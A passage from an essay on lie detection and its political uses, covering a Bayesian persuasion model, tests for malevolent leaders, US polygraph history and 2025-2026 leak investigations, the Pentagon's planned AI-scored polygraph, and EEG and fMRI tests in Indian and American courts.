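Voters could use a detector on public claims as well as promises. It seems obvious that catching more lies would leave politicians with less influence, but Min and Ederer (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, show that this needn't happen. In their model, a speaker knows whether a policy is good or bad and wants the audience to approve it either way. The audience wants to approve only good policies. A detector catches each lie with probability $q$ and never flags the truth. The speaker commits in advance to how often she will lie, and the audience knows it. (A lie here is any statement that doesn't match the facts, but since the speaker knows the facts, she also disbelieves it.)

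Suppose 30% of policies are good, and the audience approves a policy if it is at least 50% confident that it is good. The speaker always calls good policies good, and she calls a share $x$ of bad policies good too. The audience will believe an unflagged claim that a policy is good as long as

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\,x\,(1-q)} \geq 0.5$$

Out of 300 policies, 90 are good and 210 are bad. Without a detector, the speaker can call 90 of the bad policies good, because the audience will still be right half the time when it believes her. The audience then approves 180 policies, or 60%. If a detector catches half of her lies, she calls 180 bad policies good. The detector catches 90 of these lies, but the audience believes the other 90 and still approves 180 policies.

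This works until she is lying about every bad policy and can't lie about any more. Write $\mu$ for the share of policies that are good and $t$ for the confidence the audience needs. The cutoff is then

$$\bar{q} = 1-\frac{\mu(1-t)}{t(1-\mu)}$$

With these numbers it is 4/7, or about 57%. A better detector than that does reduce her success.

| Chance that the detector catches a lie | Bad policies she calls good, out of 210 | Bad policies the audience approves | Share of all policies approved |
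|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 60% |
| 50% | 180 | 90 | 60% |
| 57% (4/7) | 210 | 90 | 60% |
| 80% | 200 | 50 | 47% |
| 90% | 203 | 27 | 39% |
| 100% | Any number | 0 | 30% |

Up to the cutoff, the detector does not help the audience. The audience makes the right decision on 70% of policies, the same as if it rejected every policy without listening. At 80% detection, it makes the right decision about 83% of the time.

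Above the cutoff, the speaker also starts lying about good policies. With 80% detection, she calls 50 of the 90 good policies bad. The detector flags 40 of these lies and misses 10. The audience infers that the 40 flagged policies are good and approves them. She also truthfully calls 10 bad policies bad, which leaves 20 unflagged claims that a policy is bad. Half of these claims are false, which is just enough for the audience to approve all 20 policies. She therefore gets 10 bad policies approved while admitting that they are bad.

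Even a perfect detector can be useless in this model when the question is more complicated. Suppose a policy will create either no jobs or 20,000, and the minister says it will create 10,000. That is a lie in both cases, so voters who learn that the minister lied still don't know which one is true. Min and Ederer prove that when there are more than two possible states of the world and the audience still faces a yes-or-no decision, detection doesn't change how well either side does. If voters could insist on a yes-or-no answer to "Will it create any jobs?", the minister could no longer give an answer that is false in both cases.

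The most important assumption is that the speaker doesn't mind being caught. If being caught hurt her more than winning an approval helped her, a detector that caught half of her lies would be enough to stop her, because lying would do her more harm than good on average. Min and Ederer note that Donald Trump made false claims more often during his first presidency as fact-checkers gave him more attention. This fits a speaker who loses nothing by being caught, but he is only one politician, and his rate of false claims could have risen for other reasons.

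The results also assume that the speaker keeps to the rule she has announced, as a press office with a long record might. Min and Ederer consider what happens when her commitment binds only some of the time. If it usually binds, the main results still hold. If it binds only a third of the time, a better detector can leave the audience worse off. In the example, the audience is right about 80% of the time when the detector catches 35% of lies, but only 70% of the time when it catches 36%. With the weaker detector, nobody believes the speaker when she calls a policy good, so her best hope is to call good policies bad and get caught, which reveals that they are good. With the slightly stronger detector, people believe her enough that she can mislead them again.

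Detection is more effective in other models. Min and Ederer cite work by Dziuda and Salas, who found that it reduces lying when speakers can't commit in advance. In *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022), the listener has to pay for each check. Speakers with good news make precise, true claims, and those with bad news imitate them and risk an inspection. Other speakers make vague claims, which the listener never inspects.

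Imperfect lie detectors give rulers an advantage over voters. A dictator can imprison anyone who fails the test, so he gains something even from a detector that catches a fifth of plotters. A detector that catches half of a politician's lies may not help voters at all unless they or the courts punish her for the lies it catches.

### Testing leaders for dangerous traits

Tests could also detect lasting personality traits, as well as lies. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann propose developing manipulation-proof tests for malevolent traits, by which they mean high levels of psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism. They argue that people with these traits have done enormous harm as dictators and could do more with advanced technology. The tests could help keep them from leading governments or powerful companies.

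Existing questionnaires are easy to fake, and manipulative people may be especially good at faking them. Giving a questionnaire under a working lie detector would solve part of the problem, because a candidate could no longer safely deny enjoying other people's pain. But a narcissist may sincerely believe that he is generous and modest, in which case he would pass. A test that measured the trait itself wouldn't depend on what he believes about himself.

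Character traits are relevant to promises too. If a president's intentions are likely to change once she has more power, other countries might learn more from knowing that she isn't cruel or ruthless than from knowing that she means what she says today. Nobody has shown that a test taken before an election can predict how someone will behave with great power, and it would take decades to find out, since few people ever hold that much power.

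Errors would be common but perhaps tolerable when screening candidates for high office. If 50 of 1,000 candidates were malevolent, a test that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would flag 45 malevolent candidates and 95 harmless ones. Barring all 140 would be unfair to most of them, but the public could still choose from 860 candidates, only five of them malevolent. The same error rate would do more harm in an army, which would lose a tenth of its loyal officers.

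Deliberate abuse worries me more than error, because whoever controls which candidates pass can decide elections. In Iran, the Supreme Leader appoints half the members of the Guardian Council, which already chooses who may run for president. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and locked them in hospitals. A government with an official test for malevolence could do the same to its opponents, and the better the test's reputation, the more people would believe the result.

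In comments to 80,000 Hours about AI and coups, Shulman points out that election supervisors in the United States have to include representatives of both parties, because neither would trust a referee from the other. He wants the same sort of joint auditing for AI systems that control armed force. A body that runs lie-detection tests could work the same way, with each party bringing its own examiners and device. The drawback is that such a body may deadlock. The Federal Election Commission often does, because it has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to act.

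Publishing the results would be safer than automatically barring people who fail. Voters could then ignore a test they thought was rigged, although they could also elect someone who had failed an honest one. The law could limit the test to candidates for a few very powerful offices and set the questions in advance, so that examiners couldn't ask about a candidate's politics or private life. It could also require the examiners to take the test themselves. These rules need courts or rival parties strong enough to enforce them, so they would work best before a malevolent leader took power. Once in office, he could abolish the test or use it on everyone else.

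## The polygraph in the United States government

Federal agencies in the United States have tested their own staff with the polygraph since the 1940s, though nobody screens presidents with one. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets federal staff, runs a school that trains the examiners for more than 12 weeks. DCSA says the school also oversees 30 federal polygraph programmes. These programmes test job applicants, re-test existing staff every few years, and question people about particular incidents such as a leak.

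### How an examination runs

An examination usually takes a few hours, though the person is attached to the machine for only part of that time. Suppose money has disappeared from an agency's safe. The examiner first talks to a clerk about the theft, explains how the machine works, and goes through every question so that none surprises her. He then puts tubes around her chest to record her breathing, a cuff on her arm for pulse and blood pressure, and electrodes on her fingers for sweat. He asks some neutral questions ("Is today Tuesday?"), some about the crime ("Did you take the money from the safe?"), and some vaguer ones about her past ("Before this year, did you ever take anything that wasn't yours?").

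The examiner compares her reactions to the questions about the safe with those to the vague questions. In theory, a thief reacts more to the questions about the safe, while an innocent clerk reacts more to the vague ones, because nearly everyone has taken something at some point and she worries that her "no" may be false.

The theory can be wrong about both innocent and guilty people. An innocent clerk who is terrified of losing her job may react most to the accusation and so fail the test. The National Research Council panel found evidence that this may happen more to truthful people who belong to stigmatised groups or whom others already believe guilty. A thief can pass by exaggerating her reaction to the vague questions. Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA* describes one method, which is to press on a drawing pin hidden in a shoe.

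Screening is harder still, because the examiner has no specific incident to ask about, such as money missing from a safe, and has to ask something general like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An officer who once told his wife when his ship would sail may not know whether an honest answer is yes or no. Another officer who did the same thing may have forgotten it. Their charts could look quite different even though their conduct was the same.

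Failing a polygraph test can end a career. George Maschke had held an Army security clearance for over 11 years when he applied to the FBI, and by his account he told the truth in his 1995 examination. Undark describes a blog post in which he recalled the examiner telling him that the machine showed deception about keeping secrets and about contacts with foreign intelligence agencies. He later co-founded a website that campaigns against the polygraph.

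### Why people confess

When the charts suggest deception, the examiner usually asks the person for an explanation. The *Polygraph Document Vault*, an archive kept by opponents of the test, holds a 70-page government handbook from 2013 with a section on structured "post-test" interrogation. Many people admit something at this point, and some do so before the machine is switched on.

A polygraph can lead people to confess even if its readings mean nothing. Suppose an employee once took secret papers home. If she admits it, she gets a reprimand, which she counts as a loss of 2. If she denies it and fails the test, she loses her job, which she counts as a loss of 10. She does better to admit it if she thinks her chance of failing is more than 20%, whatever the machine's true accuracy.

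Psychologists use a version of this trick, called the bogus pipeline, in which they question people who are attached to a fake polygraph and believe it is real. The National Research Council panel found no evidence that people confess more readily when attached to a real polygraph than to a fake one. The panel still thought that polygraph screening probably deters some misconduct and produces some admissions, as agencies claim. It attributed these benefits to people's faith in the test and expected them to shrink if evidence against the test accumulated.

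Innocent people feel the same pressure. American police are allowed to tell a suspect that he failed when he passed. In 2023, the psychologists Ben Denkinger and William Iacono searched a national register of exonerations and found 56 people who had taken a polygraph test during an interrogation and then confessed to something they hadn't done. In 36 of these cases the examiner had reached a clear verdict, and only 8 of those verdicts correctly cleared the suspect. The cases show that passing gives a suspect little protection when the examiner can misreport the result. The study doesn't measure how often polygraph tests produce false confessions, because it looked only at people who had falsely confessed.

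Confessions also make the polygraph look more accurate than it is. Suppose police test 100 thieves by tossing a coin for each, and tell the 50 who get tails that they failed. They interrogate those 50, of whom 20 confess, and send the other 50 home, so none of them confesses. A researcher who later checks the results against the confessions will find 20 confirmed thieves, all of whom failed, so the coin will seem to have made no errors.

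Examiners also get feedback that overstates their accuracy. Skeptical Inquirer (2005) describes one who told Minnesota's legislature in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake". That may well have been true, but mistakes rarely come to light, because agencies tend to use the polygraph when they have little other evidence and seldom keep investigating someone who has passed.

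### What the reviews found

In 1999 the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, began its first polygraph screening programme after suspicions of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. It tested about 800 people in high-risk jobs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Many of the laboratories' scientists objected, and the dispute led to the National Research Council panel's 2003 review.

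The panel used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. All of them involved specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and most of the relevant research was too weak to win funding from the main American science agencies. The panel concluded that a polygraph can tell lies from truth about a specific incident "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the liars haven't been taught to beat it. It expected the polygraph to be less accurate in screening.

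To show what this meant for the laboratories, the panel imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It gave the test an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person 90% of the time. (A coin toss would score 0.50.) This was generous, because the panel thought real screening would do worse. An examiner can then choose how suspicious a chart has to look before someone fails:

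| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail, out of 10 | Loyal employees who fail, out of 9,990 | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| To accuse few loyal employees | 2 | 39 | 5% |

With the first setting, the laboratories would have to investigate about 200 loyal people for each spy. With the second, eight spies would pass the test and go back to work. The panel pointed out that the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the FBI all reported that very few people failed, which was possible only if their tests missed most of the deceptive people who took them. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for the Soviet Union.

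The panel advised agencies that kept using the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It was most worried about security officials who trusted the test so much that they relaxed other precautions.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*, the Energy Department stopped testing applicants and staff in 2006 unless it had a specific reason, but refused to give up the polygraph. The CIA and the FBI kept screening. One explanation is that weapons scientists could judge the evidence for themselves and find other jobs, so the department had more to lose by annoying them than the CIA did by annoying its applicants.

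Later reviews disagree, mostly according to who wrote them. Iacono and the psychologist Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer research in 2019 and concluded that the panel's judgement still held. In 2021, Charles Honts, a psychologist who had spent years giving polygraph tests, published a much more favourable analysis of the standard test with two colleagues. Much of the dispute is about whether to trust studies that use confessions to establish who was lying.

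The American Polygraph Association claims that polygraph tests are 80% to 94% accurate. Even at 94% accuracy, with 6% of truthful people failing, the Pentagon would wrongly suspect about 168,000 people if it tested all 2.8 million of its employees.

### Forbidden to employers, allowed to government

American courts rejected lie detection almost as soon as it existed. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court in Washington refused to admit the result of an early blood-pressure test because scientists didn't yet accept the method. Most courts still exclude polygraph results. When the Supreme Court upheld the military courts' ban in *Scheffer*, it wrote that there is "simply no consensus that polygraph evidence is reliable".

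New Mexico, however, generally admits polygraph evidence, and some other states have admitted it when both sides agreed beforehand. *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) opens with the case of Emmanuel Mervilus, who offered to take a polygraph test after police in New Jersey accused him of robbery in 2006. He took it a few days after his mother died, and he failed. The examiner told the jury that the polygraph was a reliable "truth indicator", and the judge sentenced Mervilus to 11 years in prison. An appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the test had swayed the jury.

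A bigger gap is that courts usually admit a confession made during a polygraph examination. The jury never sees the chart, but it may hear what a suspect said after an examiner told him, truthfully or not, that the chart showed he was lying.

Congress worried about polygraph testing of federal employees long before it protected private-sector employees. By the early 1960s, federal agencies were giving around 19,000 tests a year, and Congress found too little evidence that the tests worked as a screening tool. In 1983, President Reagan responded to leaks with a directive that would have allowed agencies to test more than 22,000 employees, as EBP Society's *The effectiveness and future of polygraph testing* recounts. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the research and found that it didn't support screening, and the administration soon withdrew the plan. When Reagan tried again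 in 1985, his Secretary of State, George Shultz, said he would resign if he had to take regular tests, and the White House backed down.

Meanwhile, private employers were giving perhaps two million tests a year, mostly to job applicants. Trade unions and the American Civil Liberties Union took up the case of workers such as shop assistants and bank clerks, arguing that honest people were losing jobs because of the tests and that the tests gave employers an excuse to ask about union sympathies, sex and religion. Psychologists testified that the science was poor. Retailers and the polygraph examiners' trade association lobbied against a ban. Representative Pat Williams, a Democrat from Montana, sponsored the bill in the House, and Senators Edward Kennedy, a liberal, and Orrin Hatch, a conservative, backed it in the Senate.

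The result was the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which stops most private employers from requiring or suggesting a test, and from accepting the results of one a worker has taken elsewhere. It makes exceptions for security firms, for some drug companies and for employers investigating a theft with grounds to suspect a particular worker. Federal, state and local governments are exempt altogether, and security agencies may also test their contractors' staff.

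Politics explains why the government exemption survived better than the science does, since the Office of Technology Assessment had found little support for screening in government either. In 1985 the FBI arrested several spies, including John Walker, who had sold the Navy's codes to the Soviet Union for about 17 years, and Congress responded by letting the Pentagon test thousands of staff with access to secrets. The intelligence agencies could also point to a long record of admissions from polygraph tests. The bill's sponsors wanted to protect workers from their employers, and opposing the agencies as well would probably have lost them votes they needed.

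Police forces can give every recruit a polygraph test, although a supermarket can't test applicants for cashier jobs. According to Justice Department figures from 2007, more than three-quarters of urban police and sheriff's departments used lie detectors in hiring.

### The leak hunts of 2025 and 2026

During Donald Trump's second presidency, officials increasingly used the polygraph to look for people who had talked to journalists. In the spring of 2025, news leaked of a planned Pentagon briefing on China for the businessman Elon Musk. According to an account in CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened two senior officers with the polygraph. He shouted at one of them, Admiral Christopher Grady, but never had him tested.

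Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ordered widespread polygraph tests in her department to find leakers. The acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency reportedly had to take one, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump DOJ’s Paranoid Leak Hunt Turns on Its Own Loyalists*.

In October 2025, reporters obtained draft memos by Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg that would have required thousands of Pentagon headquarters staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and introduced random polygraph tests for anyone from four-star generals to administrative assistants. The memos called protecting sensitive information "paramount". A Pentagon spokesperson disputed the press accounts, according to GreaterGood's *Generals Face Random Polygraphs As Pentagon Secrecy Rules Tighten*.

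In May 2026, the broadcaster MS NOW reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had ordered polygraph tests for more than two dozen people, including current and former members of his security detail and computer staff. One of the broadcaster's sources said that dozens of agents had taken tests several months earlier, after reports that Patel had asked for a gun (Lyn, 2026). An FBI spokesman declined to say whether Patel had ordered the May tests.

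The largest known hunt for leakers followed reports that the war with Iran was using up American stocks of long-range missiles and Patriot interceptors. In July 2026, Hegseth announced a joint task force with the Justice Department to find and prosecute leakers, saying, "Leaked information risks lives." In August, investigators polygraphed about 50 of the 1,500 to 2,000 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff, which helps coordinate war plans. They asked them whether they had given classified information to the press and whether they had revealed the shortages, according to Swan, Entous and Haberman, in *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests*. CBS News reported that those tested over the summer also included officials at Central Command and other combatant commanders. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wouldn't discuss the tests but said that securing classified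 information was critical to the safety of the country and its troops.

Later in 2026, according to Bloomberg, the attorney general's chief of staff, Jordan Fox, told Trump's own appointees at the Justice Department that one of them was a leaker, gave them 48 hours to confess, and warned that they might otherwise face polygraph tests. The ultimatum used the confession effect without a polygraph being present. A spokesperson said that leaks about investigations could endanger national security and public safety and make it harder to prosecute criminals.

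Claims about why officials ordered these tests are less certain than the tests themselves, since they mostly come from anonymous sources:

- People familiar with the Joint Staff tests told The New York Times that the aim seemed to be partly to scare others out of talking to journalists, as ABP Live's *Pentagon Conducts Polygraph Tests On 50 US Military Staff* relays.
- One source told CBS News that investigators were worried about a foreign agent, because so few people had known the figures on weapons stocks. Others said Trump was furious.
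- MS NOW's sources said Patel was in "panic mode" about losing his job. The FBI's spokesman replied that the only people panicking were in the media.
- The Daily Beast describes the wider campaign as an attempt to root out disloyalty. The Joint Staff questions that journalists have described were about leaks, not about support for the president.

Federal law and Pentagon rules restrict these tests. Investigators need a person's consent to use one to resolve serious suspicions about them. But consent means less if the person who decides on promotions sees refusal as a sign of guilt. Hegseth chose not to promote the second officer he had threatened, Lieutenant General Doug Sims, although the reports don't establish that the suspected leak was the reason.

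Two of CBS News' sources said that nobody failed the questions about leaking, but this is only weak evidence that no leaker was among those tested. Suppose the examiners tested 50 people using the strict setting from the National Research Council's example, which catches most spies. Even if all 50 were truthful, the chance that nobody would fail is about 1 in 6,000. With the lenient setting, it is far more likely that nobody would fail, but a leaker has an 80% chance of passing. If investigators had thought it 50% likely that one of the 50 was a leaker, learning that nobody failed under the lenient setting should have lowered that only to about 45%.

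The tests may still have worked as a threat. An officer thinking of calling a journalist doesn't know how the examiner will set the machine and has just seen 50 colleagues questioned.

### Polygraph Next

The Pentagon also wants a better machine, and DCSA's budget request for 2027 includes money for a programme called Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next. *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would cost 6.42 million dollars in 2027 and roughly 6 million a year after that until 2031. Congress hadn't approved the request by 25 September 2026. Digital Trends points out that the total of about 30.3 million dollars isn't final, because the budget lists the programme's cost as continuing.

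One of the programme's two main parts is "standoff sensing", which means measuring the body without touching it. In 2023, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose two companies to build prototypes. Presage Technologies says it can measure pulse and breathing with ordinary cameras, while Altec Research tracks head movements, the temperature of facial skin and the activity of its pores. DCSA expects contactless sensors to be quicker and to avoid inconsistencies in how examiners attach equipment.

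The other part is AI that would score the readings and advise the examiner. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon argued in an earlier call for proposals that examiners do too much by hand and make mistakes. Software would at least give the same chart the same score every time, and it might also detect patterns that people miss.

A consistent score can still be wrong. Software has to be trained on examples in which somebody knows who lied. If DCSA used old examinations that confessions had confirmed, the software would learn to imitate the examiners, including their mistakes. (In the coin-toss example, it would look for whatever the people who got tails had in common.) A Pentagon official told Defense News in July 2026 that the department trains its models mainly on laboratory studies with volunteers. Researchers in those studies know who lied, but a volunteer who lies about a mock theft has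 much less to fear than an innocent officer whose career is at stake. The National Research Council panel expected computer scoring to bring modest gains at best, because no scoring method can add information that the body's reactions don't contain.

DCSA has since tried to calm fears about the AI. Slides that Defense News obtained, dated from 2021 to 2025, described software to detect emotions and "deceptive speech". The Air Force had trained an early model partly on text from Twitter and Reddit. One slide, from May 2025, showed an animated interviewer questioning an applicant while language models analysed his face, voice and words. After Defense News asked about criticisms of this work, DCSA said that active research on "Modernizing Polygraph" doesn't use:

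- generative AI or large language models
- coding of facial expressions or micro-expressions
- analysis of the voice

The statement doesn't cover other kinds of AI that look for deception in written or spoken language. It also doesn't rule out AI scoring of pulse, breathing or skin temperature, which the budget request describes. The excluded methods could return, since the Pentagon will keep watching them for possible use "down the road". DCSA wouldn't explain the scope of "Modernizing Polygraph", a different name from the one in the budget.

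Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents people with security clearances, told Defense News that AI scoring would change the examiner's role. At present, a machine records the body's responses and an examiner gives an opinion on them. With AI scoring, the machine would produce the first assessment, and an examiner might hesitate to overrule it.

Contactless sensors could matter more than the scoring because they would make secret tests possible, though the reported plans don't propose them. Today's polygraph uses tubes and a cuff that the person being tested is bound to notice. A camera that reads a pulse from across the room could test people during an ordinary meeting without their knowledge, and a rule that requires consent does little for people who don't know they are being tested.

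### If the test became accurate

Some of the American rules would lose their justification if Polygraph Next, or something after it, worked almost perfectly.

| Rule | Does it depend on the test's errors? | Likely effect of a near-perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Most courts exclude the results | Mostly | Judges would have to find another reason, such as protecting the jury's role |
| The Energy Department tests only for a specific reason | Largely | The department could justify screening everyone again |
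| Agencies should only investigate after a failed test (the panel's advice) | Yes | Agencies could dismiss people on the result alone |
| Private employers can't use lie detectors | Only partly | The ban would still apply, but employers would press for repeal |
| Investigators sometimes need consent | No | The rule would still apply, but refusing would look worse |

The 1988 Act would hold up best, because it covers any device used to judge a person's honesty. It also addresses a problem that more accurate tests would make worse. If a perfect test existed and employers could accept the results, the most honest applicants would volunteer for it, and employers would start to suspect those who didn't. Soon almost everyone would have to take it, even though no employer had demanded it. Because the Act bars employers from accepting the results, applicants gain nothing by volunteering.

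Government employees have no such protection. The polygraph's errors now protect some of them, because an agency that took every failed test seriously would have to investigate or lose too many good people. An accurate test would remove that protection. If a test were right 99.99% of the time, the Pentagon could question all 2,000 members of the Joint Staff and expect to find a single leaker while falsely accusing an average of 0.2 people.

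That would help if the leaker were selling war plans to Iran, but it would do harm if he had told the public about a dangerous shortage that officials were hiding from Congress. An agency can't use a lie detector to decide which kind of leak deserves punishment. Limits on what examiners may ask would help. Some federal tests already cover only subjects such as espionage, sabotage and leaks, while others also cover crimes and drug use. A ban on questions about reports of wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general would make sense however accurate the test was.

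A trusted test would also make police bluffs more effective. A suspect who is told he failed a polygraph can reasonably doubt the result. If everyone knew the test was almost never wrong, an innocent suspect who was told he failed might conclude that no jury would believe him, and confess to get a shorter sentence. Police could then get false confessions by lying about the results, even if the test itself was accurate. The law could prevent this by requiring examiners to give the original recordings to the suspect's lawyer before any further questioning.

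## Brain tests in police investigations and courts

A polygraph records sweat and pulse, which fear can change as easily as lying can. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by measuring the brain. One method records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) to check whether a suspect recognises details of a crime. Another tracks blood flow in the brain with a scanner (functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI) to compare someone's truthful answers with their false ones. Indian police have used an EEG test for about two decades. In the United States, defendants have paid for fMRI tests, but judges have kept the results from juries.

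### Recognising the knife

If police show a murder suspect a picture of the knife that killed the victim and he recognises it, his brain will usually produce a spike of electrical activity, known as the P300, about a third of a second later. The World Economic Forum (2017), which gives this example, describes the response as uncontrollable but warns that people can trick the test.

The brain-based version of the concealed information test uses electrodes on the scalp instead of the fingers. The examiner shows the knife used in the crime among pictures of other weapons and repeats the series many times, because a single response is too small to distinguish from other brain activity. If recognition raises the signal by 5 microvolts, for example, unrelated activity might shift each reading by about 15 microvolts in either direction. Averaging over $n$ showings divides that noise by $\sqrt{n}$,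 so 36 showings reduce it to 2.5 microvolts, which is low enough for the response to stand out.

The psychologists Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin published the best-known study in 1991. Twenty volunteers each carried out one of two pretend spying missions. The researchers tested every volunteer on both missions, so each was "guilty" of one and "innocent" of the other. Of the 40 tests, 35 were correct, five were inconclusive and none were wrong. The result is impressive, but the volunteers had studied the details of their missions thoroughly, whereas a burglar who grabs a bag in the dark may not notice its colour.

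A guilty person can also beat the test. He can't easily stop his brain from responding to the knife, but he can make it respond to the other weapons too. In 2004, Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues taught students to perform a secret action, such as wiggling a toe or imagining a slap, whenever certain irrelevant items appeared. The test caught 82% of "guilty" students who hadn't learned the trick and 18% of those who had. Rosenfeld later designed a version that is much harder to beat, partly because the secret actions slow people's answers.

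### Lying in a scanner

fMRI lie detection is based on the theory that lying takes more mental effort, because a liar has to hold back the truth as well as produce a false answer. Active parts of the brain receive more oxygen-rich blood, which the scanner can detect. But the same areas are also active in other demanding tasks, so a truthful person struggling to remember a date might look like a liar.

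In a 2005 study, the psychiatrist Andrew Kozel and colleagues told volunteers to take either a ring or a watch from a drawer and then deny having taken either. The researchers promised them an extra 50 dollars if their lie went undetected. They used one group of volunteers to work out which brain areas to look at, then tested the method on another 31 people. It correctly identified the stolen item for 28 of them, or 90%.

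But everyone had stolen either the ring or the watch, so guessing would have been right half the time, and the study didn't test whether the method could clear an innocent person. In 2009 the team tried a harder test, in which some volunteers committed a mock act of sabotage and others did nothing wrong. The scans flagged all nine saboteurs but also ten of the 15 innocent people. If police used that test on suspects with an even chance of guilt, 40% of those it flagged would be innocent.

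Scanners can also look for recognition, since brain activity differs when people see something familiar, according to Rissman and Murphy's *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading* (2024). In an earlier experiment, Jesse Rissman and colleagues had volunteers study 200 faces, then scanned their brains as they looked at old and new ones. Software could usually tell whether a volunteer felt a face was familiar, but it was much worse at telling whether they had actually seen it before. A witness who sincerely but wrongly remembers a face could therefore look the same on a scan as one who remembers it correctly.

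People can beat fMRI tests as well. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues found in 2011 that tiny finger and toe movements cut the accuracy of one recognition test from 100% to 33%. BBC Science Focus' *Could we see brain scanners used in criminal cases?* describes volunteers who hid their memories of faces by claiming not to know familiar ones and to know unfamiliar ones. Their brain activity convinced the machine that they were telling the truth. Someone who simply refuses to cooperate can ruin the scan by moving slightly, as the law professor Emily Murphy explains in *Can the Police Require a Brain Scan?*

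Most laboratory lies also differ from real ones. In an EEG study reported by PsyPost, researchers told participants when to lie about their own lives. A real suspect chooses when to lie, may have rehearsed his story for months, and could go to prison if nobody believes him. Nobody knows how much these differences change the brain's response. Geukes (2024), writing about neurotechnology in criminal justice, argues that researchers should prioritize validating a test for its intended use. For a test of suspects, that would mean using it in real cases and later using other evidence to establish who was guilty.

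### The conviction of Aditi Sharma

Indian police used brain tests before such studies had been done. In 2008 a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé, Udit Bharati. Prosecutors said she had given him food laced with arsenic. The evidence included a Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature (BEOS) test, which she had agreed to take. According to Neurosity, a company that sells EEG headsets, investigators fitted her with an EEG cap and read out first-person statements about the murder, such as "I bought arsenic".

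The person taking a BEOS test doesn't have to answer anything. They usually sit quietly in an empty room and listen to a series of short statements, according to Science's *Mind reader?* (2025). Software then looks for signs that they lived through the events rather than just heard about them. If the software could do this, it would solve a serious problem with recognition tests. Sharma would have learned from the police and the press how Bharati died whether or not she had killed him, but she would have experienced the killing only if she did it.

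The judge accepted this claim, defended the method over nine pages of his judgment and sentenced her to life in prison. Independent scientists had not shown that the software could tell experience from knowledge. Even if it could, it might have misled the court, because an innocent woman could also have had some of the experiences the statements described, such as meeting Bharati at a McDonald's.

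Also in 2008, a committee the Indian government set up to review BEOS called it "sub-optimal", according to Moens in *UN warns against technology used to read citizens' minds*. BBC Science Focus reports that Sharma was later free pending her appeal.

### What the Indian Supreme Court ruled

In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court considered polygraphs, narcoanalysis (sedating a suspect so that he talks more freely), and a brain-wave test related to BEOS. It ruled that forcing anyone to undergo them violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination, as Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026) summarises. The judges reasoned that a brain test conveys what a suspect knows, even if he never speaks. Police may take fingerprints or blood by force because these don't convey his knowledge.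 The judges also held that forcibly intruding on someone's mind violates his personal liberty.

The judges discussed the tests' errors at length, but their objection to compulsion would apply to a perfect test as well.

This ruling would have stopped the court from treating Sharma's test result as evidence in itself, but it wouldn't have prevented the test, since she had agreed to it. Under *Selvi*, courts can't treat results as evidence in themselves even when the suspect consents, because he has no conscious control over his responses. They can, however, admit things that police find with the help of a voluntary test. For example, if a suspect agrees to a test, his brain responds to a picture of a particular well, and police then find the knife there, the knife can be evidence although the brain recording can't.

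Police therefore still have a reason to use the test, as long as a magistrate records the suspect's consent. South First's *Karnataka Police is encouraging Brain Fingerprinting tech for crime detection* (2022) reports that a senior officer in Karnataka, the state that lost the *Selvi* case, sent every police station a circular that year asking investigators to use BEOS. Moens writes that police have used it in hundreds of cases, including murder, rape and terrorism cases. Police in Nepal also used both BEOS and a P300 test in a murder investigation in 2024.

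Some suspects ask for the test themselves. Science described the case of Surjaram, a man whom a schoolgirl accused of raping her at knifepoint in 2021. He denied it, sought bail and asked for three forensic tests, including BEOS, to prove his innocence. A man in jail has a strong reason to volunteer for anything that might get him out, so it is hard to say how free such a choice is. A guilty man might also reasonably risk an unproven test, especially if the judge can't treat a failure as evidence against him.

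### Lorne Semrau's three scans

American judges have had to deal with brain tests mainly because defendants wanted to use them. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, and prosecutors accused him of overbilling government health insurance. He said the billing codes were confusing and he had made honest mistakes. A recognition test would have been useless because the dispute was over whether he had meant to cheat, not whether he knew about the bills.

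Semrau's lawyer turned to Steven Laken, the head of Cephos, who had co-written both of Kozel's studies. Laken scanned Semrau twice, asking about a different kind of billing each time. Semrau passed one scan and failed the other. Laken blamed tiredness and repeated the failed scan on another day with shorter questions, and Semrau passed. The prosecutors didn't know about the scans until afterwards.

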